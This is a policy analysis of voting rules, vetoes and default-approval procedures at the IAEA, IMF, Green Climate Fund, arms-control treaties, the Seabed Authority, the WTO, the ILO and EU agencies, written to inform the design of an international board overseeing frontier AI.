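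The Board adopted its resolutions of 25 February and 18 March without a vote, but by 1 April the consensus had broken down. In *Pressure on Pyongyang increases*, Whitaker (1993) reported that China and Libya voted against the finding, while India, Pakistan, Syria and Vietnam abstained. Under a consensus rule, either China or Libya could have blocked it. The Security Council responded 40 days later, on 11 May, when it adopted a resolution by 13 votes to none (UN Security Council, 1993). China could have vetoed the resolution but abstained, as did Pakistan.

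None of this made North Korea comply. In February 2003 Blix's successor, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Board that the country had been in "chronic non-compliance" for ten years, according to a transcript published by the Acronym Institute. The Board could establish the facts and refer the case, but only governments could pressure North Korea. China, which had the most influence there, had voted against the referral.

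The IAEA Board took longer to refer Iran's case to the Security Council than North Korea's, although it had the same number of seats and the same voting rule. North Korea's case went from the first discrepancies to referral in about nine months. The Board took up Iran's undeclared nuclear work in 2003 but did not refer the case until 2006, after Britain, France and Germany had spent more than two years trying to negotiate a settlement. The difference came mainly from how long governments thought talks were worth pursuing.

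### Shared seats and weighted votes at the IMF

The IMF began with 44 member countries and 12 directors. By 2008 it had 185 members and 24 directors, according to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Governance of the IMF* (2008). Eight countries had a director to themselves. The other 16 directors held constituency seats, each shared by several members, and represented an average of 10.9 countries. The equivalent average at the World Health Organization was 5.6.

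Each member country gets the same number of basic votes, plus others that depend on its quota, a financial stake broadly linked to its place in the world economy. The director of a constituency must cast all its votes together. Suppose a constituency holds 3 per cent of the total vote, and countries with 1.8 percentage points support a loan while those with 1.2 oppose it. If the director votes in favour, all 3 points count in favour. Grouping countries this way keeps the number of speakers down, but it also hides disagreement within the group.

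Sharing a board seat becomes harder as the group of countries grows. In 2018 two IMF directors represented 46 African countries, according to *Governance of the IMF* (Kim, de Las Casas and Abrams 2018), an update of the 2008 evaluation. A director who spent half an hour consulting each of 23 governments would need 11.5 hours for one round. Some directors wanted to add another African seat. In 2009 and 2010 the board had discussed shrinking to 20 seats, but the directors doubted that this would make it more efficient and feared that deeper cuts would damage representation.

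The IMF's board seldom counts votes. Its directors decide by consensus, but "in the shadow of voting power", as Kim and colleagues put it, because everybody knows who would win a vote. The IMF's managers therefore tend to bring proposals that the largest shareholders can accept. Directors from smaller countries can gain influence through careful preparation and good arguments, and sometimes hold the swing votes. But the board normally takes a director's silence as agreement with the staff's report, and many of the directors with the least power stay silent. In the 2008 evaluation's survey, 67 per cent of directors from low-income countries said they could criticise the staff freely only rarely or only on some issues.

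The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office concluded in 2008 that effectiveness was the strongest aspect of the IMF's governance, while accountability and members' voice were the weakest. Ten years and several reforms later, Kim and colleagues found the same strengths and weaknesses. The IMF had responded quickly to the global financial crisis, and voting power had moved towards emerging economies, but many of them still considered themselves underrepresented.

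The IMF's speed in a crisis is weak evidence of how fast 24 directors can decide, because decisions moved out of the boardroom when a crisis threatened the whole financial system. According to the 2008 evaluation, a small network of senior officials, often from the G7 countries, worked out a strategy with the IMF's managers in conference calls and private meetings, usually without official minutes. The staff filled in the details, and the managers took the package to the board for approval. The evaluators estimated that this took a fraction of the time formal channels would have needed. It also left most members out until the package was ready and made it difficult to hold anyone responsible afterwards.

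Governments on an AI board would have the same incentive to settle an emergency among themselves. If the rules don't set up a small group for urgent decisions, the United States and a few others may well form their own, and the rest of the board would have no say in its membership.

The IMF's directors saved time on routine business by doing more of it in writing. Starting in 1999, the board's meeting time fell from about 600 hours a year to 400, while the number of written statements directors circulated beforehand rose fivefold, to more than 4,000 a year. Most board members thought the quality of decisions had not suffered. But directors also attended less often. When the board discussed loans in 2006, only four of the 24 directors attended on average, and deputies or advisers took the other seats.

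The board also takes some decisions on a "lapse of time" basis, without meeting. The staff circulate a proposal, and it takes effect if no director asks for a discussion by the deadline. Kim and colleagues found that the board had come to use this procedure more often for reviews of individual economies. It works well for proposals that hardly anyone would contest. It would help much less with a disputed inspection, because a single director's request is enough to require a discussion.

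The directors have been less willing to hand work to smaller groups. In 2018 any director's office could attend the board's committee meetings, which made them in effect meetings of the full board. Kim and colleagues report that some directors blamed this on their colleagues' reluctance to delegate. Members who have only a share of a seat may be especially reluctant to be left out of a discussion.

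A board that is always available is expensive. The directors' offices cost $59 million in 2007 and employed 240 people, more than 9 per cent of the IMF's staff. Directors' median time in office had also fallen to about 21 months by 2018, and board members had told the earlier evaluators that a newcomer needs six months to a year to become fully effective. Many directors therefore spend a third or more of their time in office still learning the job. An AI overseer with resident delegates would face the same difficulty, and the technology would change while the delegates were learning.

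Weighted votes also go out of date. In 2010 the IMF's members agreed to shift more than 6 per cent of quotas to emerging and developing countries, but the change took effect only in January 2016, after the US Congress ratified it. An AI overseer would first have to decide what to base the weights on. Computing power would favour the United States and China, while population would favour India and China, and either measure would leave most countries with a very small share of the votes. The IAEA's system of one vote each avoids that dispute, though the leading countries may be less willing to join if the others can outvote them.

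### The Green Climate Fund gives up the veto

The Green Climate Fund had as many board seats as the IMF, but for years it had no voting procedure. According to *Developing world split on climate finance at UN flagship fund* (2019), this effectively gave every member a veto, and the board repeatedly put off policy decisions because it could not reach consensus.

The worst failure came at a meeting in South Korea in July 2018. The board was due to consider proposals worth nearly $1 billion but did not discuss any of them, according to Down To Earth's *Despite growing demand for climate fund, nations fail to agree*. Members disagreed about process, including whether certain policies had to be in place before the Fund could start raising new money. This dispute over the agenda held up projects that everyone might have supported. In October the United States vetoed a Chinese bid for a development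 loan.

Members disagreed about whether to give up the veto. Representatives of communities vulnerable to climate change joined rich countries in calling for reform, because they wanted the money to flow faster. Emerging economies resisted, perhaps because they saw the veto as protection against rich countries that wanted to attach conditions to the money. A developing country that expected to be outvoted would have had good reason to keep it.

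The Green Climate Fund's board agreed on a voting procedure at 3 a.m. on 9 July 2019, after its meeting had overrun. Earlier attempts had failed (Bose, 2019, *Intense discussions at GCF Board prior to adoption of decision on voting*). Members may now vote, but only after all efforts to reach consensus have failed. According to sources quoted in *Green Fund Board agrees on procedure for decision-making* (Bose, 2019), developed countries had made the change "a condition" for giving the Fund more money. Under consensus, every member had a veto, but contributors could also withhold their money. Countries with authority over frontier AI developers would have similar leverage on an AI board, since they could refuse to carry out its orders.

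The board approved no projects at its July 2018 meeting and ten, worth $266.9 million, at its July 2019 meeting, according to the Green Climate Fund (2019). The number of seats was the same, so size cannot explain the difference. The reform can hardly explain it either, because members adopted the new rule in the last hours of the 2019 meeting. More likely, they were already cooperating better, perhaps because the Fund needed new money, and this led to both the approvals and the reform.

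The Fund had also built up a portfolio of 111 projects by the end of that meeting, almost all of it under the old consensus rule. The board could work under that rule, but its results were unpredictable because a single dispute could collapse a meeting. To measure the effect of the reform, researchers would need to compare how long proposals waited before and after it, including proposals that the Fund's staff held back because they expected a veto.

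In 2019, the Green Climate Fund's board members left open what should happen if someone refused to accept the result of a confidential ballot, a separate procedure in the new rules. According to the fund's *Report on the activities of the Co-Chairs*, they asked for a proposal by their next meeting, the 24th. They did not settle the matter until their 32nd meeting, in May 2022. According to the fund's *Next steps in the event that a Board member is unable* (2022), they agreed that the co-chairs would first consult the objector further.

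Another round of consultation usually won't ruin a climate project, but it could make an order to inspect or halt an AI system come too late. If an AI overseer sought consensus first and voted only as a last resort, its rules would have to set a deadline for reaching consensus, for example one day for an inspection and one hour for a halt. Otherwise a member could delay the vote by asking for more talks.

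## Can action go ahead unless the board votes to stop it?

Under a vote-to-stop rule, a measure takes effect unless enough members vote against it by a deadline, so a member gains nothing by delaying the vote. Absent and undecided members help the measure pass, whereas they help defeat a measure that needs a fixed number of votes in favour. What happens when the board does nothing can therefore matter more than the number of seats. Inspection treaties, the licensing of seabed mining and the settlement of trade disputes all use vote-to-stop rules, as does the EU's non-objection procedure, in which a larger body can object to a smaller one's draft decision.

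### Two ways to order an inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty both allow a member government to request an inspection on another member's territory. The request goes to the treaty's Executive Council, which has 41 members under the chemical weapons treaty and 51 under the test-ban treaty. A chemical weapons inspection goes ahead unless the council votes to stop it, while a test-ban inspection needs the council's approval.

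Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, lets one government request a challenge inspection of another, which goes ahead unless three quarters of all Council members vote to stop it. The requesting government writes to the Council and to the Director-General, who heads the secretariat, at the same time. The Director-General checks that the request is complete, and preparations begin. The Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection, and may do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the scope of the convention. It can keep discussing the case after that, but this may not delay the inspectors. The accused government gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive.

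The test-ban treaty, which has not yet taken effect, allows an inspection only if its Council votes in favour (CTBTO, 2022). The Director-General must pass a request for an inspection to the accused government within six hours and ask for an explanation, which is due within a further 72 hours. The Council must decide within 96 hours of the request, so it may have a day or less to consider the explanation. If at least 30 members vote in favour, inspectors must arrive within six days of the request. Otherwise, preparations for the inspection stop.

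| | Challenge inspection (chemical weapons) | On-site inspection (nuclear tests) |
|---|---|---|
| Council members | 41 | 51 |
| If nobody votes | The inspection goes ahead | The inspection does not take place |
| Votes needed | 31 to stop it | 30 to start it |
| Deadline | 12 hours | 96 hours |
| Effect of abstentions and absences | 11 are enough to save the inspection | 22 are enough to prevent it |
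| The same, if both governments concerned sit on the Council | 9 | 20 |

The last row is different because neither treaty lets the requesting or the accused government vote, although the thresholds still refer to all members.

Suppose each Council split over an inspection as the UN committee did over AI governance in November, with 43 per cent in favour, 31 per cent against and 26 per cent abstaining. The test-ban Council would not approve the inspection, because only 22 members would vote for it and 30 are needed. The chemical weapons Council would let it go ahead, because only 13 members would vote against it and 31 are needed to stop it.

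A government can also help protect an ally from a test-ban inspection by abstaining, and can say that it needed more evidence. To protect the ally from a challenge inspection, it has to vote against the inspection and persuade 30 other governments to do the same within 12 hours.

A vote-to-stop rule also makes it harder to stop a bad request. Suppose each member independently has a 60 per cent chance of getting instructions from its capital and voting in time. If all 41 members of the chemical weapons Council thought a request abusive, they would have only a 3 per cent chance of reaching the 31 votes needed to stop it. Even if each had an 80 per cent chance of voting in time, they would fail nearly one time in five. The test-ban Council must vote to approve an inspection, so missed votes can block one that every member wants. If each of its 51 members had a 60 per cent chance of voting in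 time, they would fail to approve such an inspection 37 per cent of the time. At 80 per cent they would almost never fail, and that higher chance is more likely with the test-ban Council's four-day deadline than with the chemical weapons Council's 12-hour one.

Abuse would be a serious concern for an AI overseer, because a government could request an inspection to learn a rival developer's secrets. The chemical weapons treaty has other protections against this. The inspected government may shield sensitive equipment and information unrelated to the treaty, and the Council can consider making a government that abused the procedure pay some of the cost. These protections apply during and after the inspection, so they do not slow it down.

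Under the test-ban treaty, the default changes once an inspection is under way. The inspectors send the Council a progress report within 25 days of its approval, and the inspection continues unless 26 of the 51 members vote within 72 hours to end it. Abstaining, which made approval less likely at the start, now helps to keep the inspection going. But the inspectors need 26 votes in favour to drill or to stay beyond the first 60 days. If they recommend ending the inspection early, it ends unless 34 members object.

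A body overseeing AI could set defaults the same way, based on how intrusive each step is. Inspectors might get a developer's logs unless the board objected, but need a vote in favour before copying a model's weights, which a thief or a careless official could leak. The board would then have to vote only on the steps that could do the most damage, rather than on every request.

### Why the inspection rules remain untested

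No government has requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. The test-ban treaty has never taken effect, because some of the countries whose ratification it requires have not ratified it. The thresholds are therefore evidence of what governments were willing to write into a treaty, but not of whether 41 governments would respect a 12-hour deadline in a crisis or whether the accused government would let inspectors in.

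Nobody has used challenge inspections, even though some members have broken the convention. The rule may still have deterred others. A government that cannot count on its friends to block an inspection has more reason to keep banned weapons off its territory, which would leave less to inspect. But the record of requests cannot show whether the rule deterred a government or that government never meant to cheat.

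Requesting governments also face risks that the voting rule does not reduce. They have to accuse another government openly, perhaps reveal how they learned of the suspected site, and accept that the accused may demand an inspection in return. If the inspectors find nothing, the accuser is embarrassed. Governments may therefore prefer to raise their suspicions privately. Because an inspection under the convention can go ahead without a board vote, the hardest step is now deciding to request one.

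This would matter even more in AI. A small country that depends on American cloud services would hesitate to demand an inspection of an American developer, even if the Council was unlikely to block the request. The overseer's secretariat would have less to lose, and the IAEA's secretariat formally demanded the special inspection in North Korea in 1993. An AI overseer could let its secretariat start an inspection when an incident report or a whistleblower's evidence met a published standard, and the inspection would go ahead unless the board voted to stop it.

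The North Korean case also shows that approving inspections by default does little when a state refuses them. The IAEA's Board took 16 days to back the secretariat's demand. Under the chemical weapons rule, the demand would have stood unless the Board stopped the inspection within 12 hours. North Korea would presumably have refused anyway, but the Board would have known of the refusal two weeks sooner.

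When governments finished negotiating the test-ban treaty in 1996, they did not copy the vote-to-stop rule for starting an inspection from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which they had opened for signature three years earlier. Many of them were probably more protective of their nuclear sites than of their chemical plants. The United States and China may well be as protective of their AI developers' data centres as of their nuclear sites, in which case a rule like the test-ban treaty's is the most they would accept.

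### Mining licences without a vote

The International Seabed Authority, which controls mining on the seabed beyond national waters, lets applications go ahead unless there is a vote to stop them. A government, or a company with a government's backing, submits a plan of work to the Authority's Legal and Technical Commission. The Commission decides by a simple majority whether to recommend the plan, and its recommendation goes to a Council of 36 states.

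The *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI of UNCLOS* (Centre for International Law, 1994) requires the Council to approve a recommended plan unless two-thirds of the members present and voting, including a majority in each of its chambers, vote to reject it. The plan counts as approved if the Council does not decide within a set period, normally 60 days, which the Council can extend.

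A chamber is a group of members whose votes are also counted separately. The Council has four:

- four states that consume or import large amounts of the minerals found on the seabed;
- four of the eight states that have invested most in seabed mining;
- four major exporters of the same minerals from their own territory;
- the developing states that hold the Council's other seats, some of them elected to represent special interests such as those of island states.

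If all 36 members vote, rejecting a recommended plan takes at least 24 votes, including a majority in the chamber of four investor states. If two of those states vote for the plan, it goes ahead even if the other 34 members vote against it. Double majorities like this protect minorities in many organisations, but here the minority may include the states whose companies want to mine.

If the Commission does not recommend a plan, the Council can still approve it, but only through its ordinary procedure, which means seeking consensus first and then finding a two-thirds majority that no chamber opposes. If all 36 members vote, the Commission's recommendation determines whether opponents need 24 votes to reject the plan or supporters need 24 to approve it. This gives a small committee of technical experts much of the power to issue licences, although the Council formally decides.

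Approval of an exploration plan is valid for 15 years, so if the Council does not decide within 60 days, it can create a right that outlasts most delegates' terms. Under a similar rule, a majority that wants to stop mining cannot rely on leaving the regulations unfinished. The Council has two years to complete the necessary rules once a government whose company intends to apply for a mineral extraction licence asks for them. If it misses that deadline while an application is pending, it must still consider the plan and "provisionally approve" it under whatever rules and principles already exist.

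If an AI overseer adopted this procedure for approving models, developers would not have to wait indefinitely for a divided board. But if the board had a chamber of four states with frontier AI developers, two of those states could block the rejection of a model that every other government wanted to reject. The overseer's technical staff would also come under pressure, since their recommendation would usually decide the outcome. And a developer would benefit if the board was too busy to review its application.

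The overseer could keep the 60-day deadline but reverse the default, so that a model the board had not approved by then stayed off the market. Inaction would then hurt the developer, and a hostile minority could keep out a competitor by stalling the decision. For a new model, wrongly delaying release may be a better risk than wrongly allowing it, because the board can still approve the model later but cannot recall published weights. A minor update to a model that had already passed could reasonably count as approved if the board did not act by the deadline, provided that the overseer could withdraw the approval afterwards.

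### Trade rulings that every member must oppose

The World Trade Organization (WTO) went further than either inspection treaty by letting members stop a ruling only if they all agreed. Under its predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, members had to adopt a ruling by consensus. *Chronicle of a Crisis Foretold* points out that the consensus had to include the government that had lost the case, so that government could block the ruling.

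The WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* (1994) reversed that default. A panel, usually of three people, hears each dispute and writes a report, which either side can appeal. The Dispute Settlement Body, in which every member has a seat, then adopts the result. At four points in a dispute, the next step goes ahead unless there is a consensus against it:

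| Step | When it happens without a consensus against it |
|---|---|
| Setting up a panel | At the latest, at the second meeting with the request on the agenda |
| Adopting a panel's report | Within 60 days of its circulation, unless a party appeals |
| Adopting an appeal report | Within 30 days of its circulation |
| Authorising trade retaliation | Within 30 days after the loser's time to comply runs out |

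Consensus here means that no member present formally objects. The winning government can therefore block the rejection of a ruling by attending the meeting and objecting, even if every other member dislikes the ruling. Lawyers call this rule reverse or negative consensus.

A dispute between Brazil and the United States shows that an objection only delays a panel under this rule. On 24 November 2026 Brazil made its first request for a panel on additional American duties of 25 and 12.5 per cent. The United States objected, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026), and the members set up no panel that day. But an accused government can block only the first request. If Brazil asks again, it can have a meeting within 15 days, and the panel will go ahead unless Brazil itself joins a consensus against it.

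### The veto that remained

Reverse consensus did not apply to the appointment of appeal judges. The WTO's Dispute Settlement Body appoints the seven members of the Appellate Body to four-year terms, renewable once. It does this under its ordinary rule, under which one objection blocks a decision, and the United States used that power to stop new appointments. Members' terms began to run out in June 2017, and by December 2019 only one member remained, according to *Developments Around the WTO Appellate Body*, published by Japan's trade ministry (METI). Each appeal must be heard by three members, so the Appellate Body has not heard one since. It lost its last member in 2020.

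The vacancies restored the veto over rulings because of a rule that members may not consider a panel's report for adoption until any appeal is complete. With no judges to hear it, an appeal never ends, and the ruling never takes effect. Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, the WTO's director-general, said that such a case "goes into the void", according to The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026). St. James's *WTO Appeals Paralysis Weakens Global Agricultural Trade Enforcement* reports that the United States has done this itself, by appealing a panel ruling on its Inflation Reduction Act tax credits. Any other losing government can do the same unless it has agreed not to.

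In November 2026, Colombia proposed for the 102nd time, on behalf of 132 members, that the WTO start filling the vacancies on its Appellate Body, but the United States again refused. It argues that the Appellate Body created rights and obligations that members had never agreed to, and says it has identified 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. Other governments have shared some of these concerns, while the body's defenders point out that its judges had to interpret agreements that are often vague.

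The United States says it is blocking appointments to correct judges who exceeded their powers, not simply to escape particular rulings. But the voting rule helps explain why it chose this method. It could reject a ruling only if every other member agreed, including the winner, but it could still block appointments alone. The Green Climate Fund's contributors similarly used their power to withhold money. A government that can no longer block a decision it dislikes will look for another that it can block, and an AI overseer should expect this from its most powerful members.

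The damage to the WTO has been serious but incomplete. In March 2026 Okonjo-Iweala said members had brought 22 new disputes in two years, according to EIN Presswire's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*. Members had adopted five panel reports without an appeal, and the parties had resolved eight other disputes themselves. IISD's *Unappealable but not Unappealing* found that panels still largely follow the Appellate Body's earlier rulings, which may be one reason governments keep bringing cases.

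In 2020, some members also set up a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, under which they send appeals to arbitrators. It applies only when both sides belong to it. By March 2026 it had 61 members, including China, Brazil and the European Union, but had resolved only two appeals. Okonjo-Iweala argues that the number of appeals is a poor measure of success, because members have also promised not to appeal into the void. *Appeals after the Appellate Body*, which examines cases from 2020 to 2022, warns that there were too few to support firm conclusions about how governments behave.

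Panels have kept working partly because no government can veto their members. If the two sides cannot agree on panellists within 20 days, either can ask the director-general to appoint them, which takes at most ten more days. The WTO's founders put this fallback in the same agreement that created the Appellate Body, but did not apply it to appointments there.

A proposed international agreement on AI superintelligence also includes vetoes, and an overseer could acquire others by accident if its founders considered only the votes on inspections and halts. An inspection that goes ahead by default still needs inspectors, a budget and someone to sign the order. If any of these depends on consensus, one government can stop all inspections without voting against any of them. The founders could guard against this by letting officials stay until the board chooses their successors, and by continuing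 the previous year's budget until members agree on a new one.

They would also need to decide what happens during an appeal. A developer should be able to contest an order to halt, but if the order lapsed on appeal, the appeal would work as a veto, as it does at the WTO. The order should stay in force until the judges rule. They should have a short deadline, and no single government should be able to block their appointment.

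## What do tripartite boards gain and lose?

In most international organisations only governments vote. On a tripartite board, employers and workers also have seats and their own votes, so the people affected by a rule help write it. The main example is the International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency that has set labour standards since 1919. Three research agencies of the European Union use a similar model with larger boards. The ILO's model has lasted for more than a century, but in 2012 a dispute between its employers and workers over the right to strike stopped part of its work, and a court did not give its opinion on the question until 2026.

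### Fifty-six votes in three groups

Each of the ILO's 187 member states sends two government delegates, one employer delegate and one worker delegate to its annual plenary, the International Labour Conference. According to the International Court of Justice's *Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026), the ILO's board, the Governing Body, has 56 regular members: 28 for governments, 14 for employers and 14 for workers. Ten government seats belong to the leading industrial states, much like the reserved seats at the IAEA. The employer and worker delegates at the Conference each elect their own group's members of the Governing Body, who represent employers or workers in general rather than a country.

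Each member has one vote. If all 56 vote, a decision needs 29 votes, so the 28 governments together fall one short. Either the workers or the employers can pass a decision with the support of 15 governments, but neither group can block one alone.

In practice the employers and the workers each agree on a position and send a spokesperson to argue for it. This saves time, because the board can hear two speeches instead of 28. It also makes the groups' leaders powerful. For example, when the Governing Body elected the ILO's director-general in November 2026, Spain's labour minister, Yolanda Díaz, withdrew on the day of the vote after a key union had endorsed the incumbent, Gilbert Houngbo, according to The Straits Times' *UN labour agency chief Houngbo wins second term*. The winner needs more than half of all 56 votes, according to Qazinform's *Gilbert F. Houngbo reelected as Director-General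 of International Labour Organization*. Without the 14 workers' votes, Díaz would have needed 29 of the other 42, or 69 per cent.

Houngbo won with 51 votes and five abstentions. In Arab News' *Former Togo PM re-elected as UN labor agency chief*, Díaz complains that union leaders had denied much of the world's union movement "the freedom to vote". The ballot was secret, so worker members could have ignored the endorsement, but she evidently expected too few of them to do so.

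### How the employers held up supervision

The ILO relies mostly on public scrutiny to make governments keep to the labour conventions they have ratified. A committee of 20 independent experts reads the governments' reports and comments on possible breaches. Government, employer and worker delegates then meet at the yearly Conference as the Committee on the Application of Standards and question governments about some of the cases the experts raised. The employers and workers negotiate the list of cases between them.

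Their dispute was about Convention No. 87, a 1948 treaty on freedom of association. The treaty does not mention strikes, but the experts gradually read a right to strike into it. From 1989 the employers objected that the drafters had deliberately left strikes out, and that the experts had no authority to interpret treaties. The workers replied that the freedom to organise means little without the freedom to strike, and that nobody can check whether a country complies with a treaty without interpreting it.

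In 2012 the employers refused to discuss cases that involved the right to strike, and the workers refused to accept a list without them. For the first time in its history, the committee examined no cases, according to the ILO's *Action to be taken on the request of the Workers' group* (2023). Every government due for questioning avoided it, even if its case had nothing to do with strikes. The employers could block the list because the two groups settle it by agreement, whereas in a vote the workers and governments together could have defeated them.

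The deadlock eased slowly. In 2013 the committee examined cases again, but it noted in each of its conclusions on Convention No. 87 that the employers did not accept a right to strike under it. In 2014 it failed to adopt conclusions in 19 cases. In February 2015 the two groups issued a joint statement in which they recognised industrial action by workers and employers without settling whether the treaty protects it. The committee then resumed its work, and it has almost always left strikes out of its conclusions since.

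The experts kept working throughout, since they serve as individuals and neither group could withdraw them. In 2012 they refused the employers' request for a disclaimer in their report. A year later they conceded a paragraph describing their opinions as non-binding, but they continued to comment on strikes. An AI overseer could separate fact-finding from hearings in the same way, so that a dispute between groups on the board would not also stop the inspectors' reports.

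### A majority goes to court

Under the ILO's constitution, disputes over the meaning of a labour convention go to the International Court of Justice. The Governing Body considered a referral in 2014. European, Latin American and other industrialised countries were in favour, while Asian governments preferred more talks and African governments wanted to use the Court only as a last resort. The Governing Body shelved the idea after the truce of 2015. The workers asked for a referral again on 12 July 2023, and 36 governments backed them.

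The employers objected that a tripartite screening group had to deal with the agenda first, which would have given them another chance to delay the request. But any 12 employer members, 12 worker members or 16 members of the board can force a special meeting. On 9 August all 14 worker members signed a letter asking for one, and the ILO's secretariat told the employers that nobody had the authority to block it. The International Trade Union Confederation (ITUC 2023) argued that the employers' objections had no legal basis.

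In September the employers used the same rule to demand their own special meeting, about a protocol defining the right to strike. They wanted the ILO's members to negotiate the limits of that right rather than leave them to judges. The rule let either group bring a question before the board, though neither could decide the answer. It was not especially fast, since the special meeting took place three months after the workers' letter. An AI overseer that gave minorities this power would need a deadline of a day or two for urgent cases.

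On 10 November the Governing Body approved the referral by 33 votes to 21, with two abstentions, as the ILO's *Introductory Note* (2023) records. A day later it declined to put the employers' protocol on the next Conference agenda. If all the workers voted for the referral and all the employers voted against it, the governments split 19 to seven in favour, with two abstaining.

The referral passed with 61 per cent of the votes cast for or against, which was enough for a simple majority but would have failed under a two-thirds rule. If the ILO also required a majority within each group, as the International Seabed Authority does for its chambers when they reject a mining plan, the employers could have blocked the referral alone. Founders of an AI body could therefore give a group its own seats without giving it a veto.

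The Governing Body asked the Court to answer urgently, but the opinion came 923 days after the vote. The judges collected written statements and comments, then waited more than a year before holding three days of hearings in October 2025. Britain and the United States submitted statements in May 2024 but withdrew them after elections brought in new governments. A procedure this slow may still be useful for settling what a standard means, but not for reviewing an emergency halt while the halt is in force.

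On 21 May 2026 the International Court of Justice found, by ten votes to four, that Convention No. 87 protects the right to strike. It said it was not deciding the right's "precise content, scope or conditions", according to Global Issues' *Right to strike protected under key labour treaty, says UN World Court* (2026).

The outcome partly vindicates both groups. The workers had argued in 2023 that dialogue could not resolve the dispute because the two positions were incompatible. That was hard to deny after more than 30 years of talks, and the Court did settle whether the right exists. But the employers had argued that judges could not produce a widely accepted answer to such a complicated question because labour relations differ so much between countries, and the Court did not try to decide how far the right extends.

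The workers' original request also asked whether the experts may interpret the convention and define the limits of the right to strike. The final resolution left that question out, perhaps to win over hesitant governments, and the Court declined to restore it. The judges did say that they could give "great weight" to the views of the ILO's supervisory bodies, which strengthens the experts' position. Still, the employers could accept that the right exists and keep contesting nearly everything the experts write about it.

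The Los Angeles Times' *United Nations' top court says right to strike is protected* (2026) notes that the opinion is not legally binding, although the ILO's constitution says that members refer such disputes to the Court "for decision". The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *International Court of Justice advisory opinion recognizes the right to strike* says the Governing Body was to discuss the follow-up in November 2026. STTK's *ITUC welcomes ICJ confirmation that the right to strike is protected* (2026) reports that the trade unions expect all three groups to act in good faith so that supervision can fully resume. The groups will still have to agree on a list of cases every year, which they failed to do in 2012.

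### Why consent still matters

The other members did not outvote the employers until 2023, despite the trouble the employers had caused. Going to court had substantial support in 2014, but the Governing Body chose talks and dropped the referral once employers and workers had agreed a joint statement. After the 2023 vote, the International Organisation of Employers (IOE), which represents business at the ILO, said in *Employers Persist in Advocating for Social Dialogue* that employers were deeply troubled that the ILO had not resolved the matter through dialogue.

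One reason to keep unions and employers' associations involved is that they know things governments do not know or would rather not report. They send the ILO's experts evidence of what happens in workplaces, and either can start a formal procedure against a government that has not applied a convention. Employees of AI developers could provide similar information to an AI overseer, though they would not need seats on its board to do so.

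Employers can also challenge their own governments. In August and September 2023, six national employers' organisations complained that their governments had supported the referral without the consultation that another ILO convention requires. One later withdrew its complaint. A labour standard has little effect until governments pass laws and companies follow them, and employers who helped negotiate it may be less inclined to fight it at either stage.

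Employers and workers have produced a good deal together in the ILO, which has adopted 192 conventions, six protocols and 209 recommendations since 1919. A convention needs two thirds of the votes cast at the Conference, where employers have a quarter of the delegates. If they all oppose a text, it can still pass if all the worker delegates and at least five sixths of the government delegates support it. But employers' influence starts earlier, when members decide whether to begin work on a standard. In *Breathing New Life Into Organized Labor*, the labour advocates Vogt and Mehta complain that employers remain firmly opposed to a standard on global supply chains and want the ILO to concentrate on local labour inspectors instead. The employers would presumably say that they are preventing a bad rule. Either way, the number of conventions adopted doesn't include those the ILO never began.

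A tripartite body still needs the consent of powerful governments, even when employers and workers have given theirs. In 2026 the ILO was considering job cuts because the United States, traditionally its largest contributor, had withheld payments. Withholding money gave the American government more leverage over the organisation than its one vote in 56 on the board.

### Boards of 85 in the EU

The EU has three tripartite agencies that study work and training. Eurofound researches living and working conditions, Cedefop covers vocational training, and EU-OSHA covers safety at work. Under regulations adopted in 2019, every member state has three seats on each agency's management board, one each for government, employers and workers. The 27 member states therefore have 81 seats, and the European Commission has three more, for a total of 84 votes. The European Parliament also appoints an independent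 expert as a non-voting 85th member.

At the ILO, employers and workers each have 14 seats to represent the whole world, whereas in these agencies each group has a seat for every member country. This gives each national federation a direct voice, but it makes the board 50% larger than the ILO's, even though the agencies mostly publish research.

Ordinary decisions need a majority of all members entitled to vote, or 43 of 84. The annual work programme and the budget need two thirds, or 56 votes. The table shows how many votes or absences from outside their group the employers would need to block a decision they all opposed. For the ILO, this is the number needed when all 56 members vote.

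| Decision | Total votes | Employers' votes | Votes needed to pass | Others needed to block it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILO Governing Body, ordinary decision | 56 | 14 | 29 | 14 |
| Eurofound, ordinary decision | 84 | 27 | 43 | 15 |
| Eurofound, work programme or budget | 84 | 27 | 56 | 2 |

Each of the three groups comes very close to having a veto over the work programme and the budget. If all the employers voted against a budget, governments and workers would have 54 votes between them and would need two more from the Commission to pass it. Two absences among the other members would be enough to defeat it. The rule gives each group bargaining power and encourages them to agree on the budget before the meeting, which makes the result more widely acceptable.

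Moving business from a full board to a smaller committee can change who has influence, even when every group keeps a place. An Executive Board of eight assists Eurofound's management board. Its members are the management board's chair and three deputy chairs, the coordinators of the three groups (governments, employers and workers), and one representative of the Commission. Each group and the Commission supply one of the four chairs and deputies, so each has two of the eight seats. The Commission's share rises from under 4 per cent on the full board to a quarter on the Executive Board, while each group's share falls from about a third to a quarter.

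The Executive Board prepares the full board's decisions, follows up on audits and advises the agency's director. In urgent cases it may take provisional decisions on the full board's behalf, including on the budget and on withdrawing the director's delegated powers over staff. It cannot itself adopt the annual work programme or the budget. Some other EU bodies have executive committees with much stronger powers to make binding decisions.

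### What the Commission found in 2024

The European Commission's *Evaluation of EU Agencies* (2024), which covers 2017 to 2022, found that the tripartite boards offer "significant advantages": broad representation, strategic direction and the exchange of knowledge between governments, employers and unions from every member state. It also found that, because the boards are so large, they are relatively expensive to run, their meetings tend to be long and complicated, and decisions can be difficult to reach. It advised Cedefop's board to review how it works and to spend more of its agenda on policy and less on administration.

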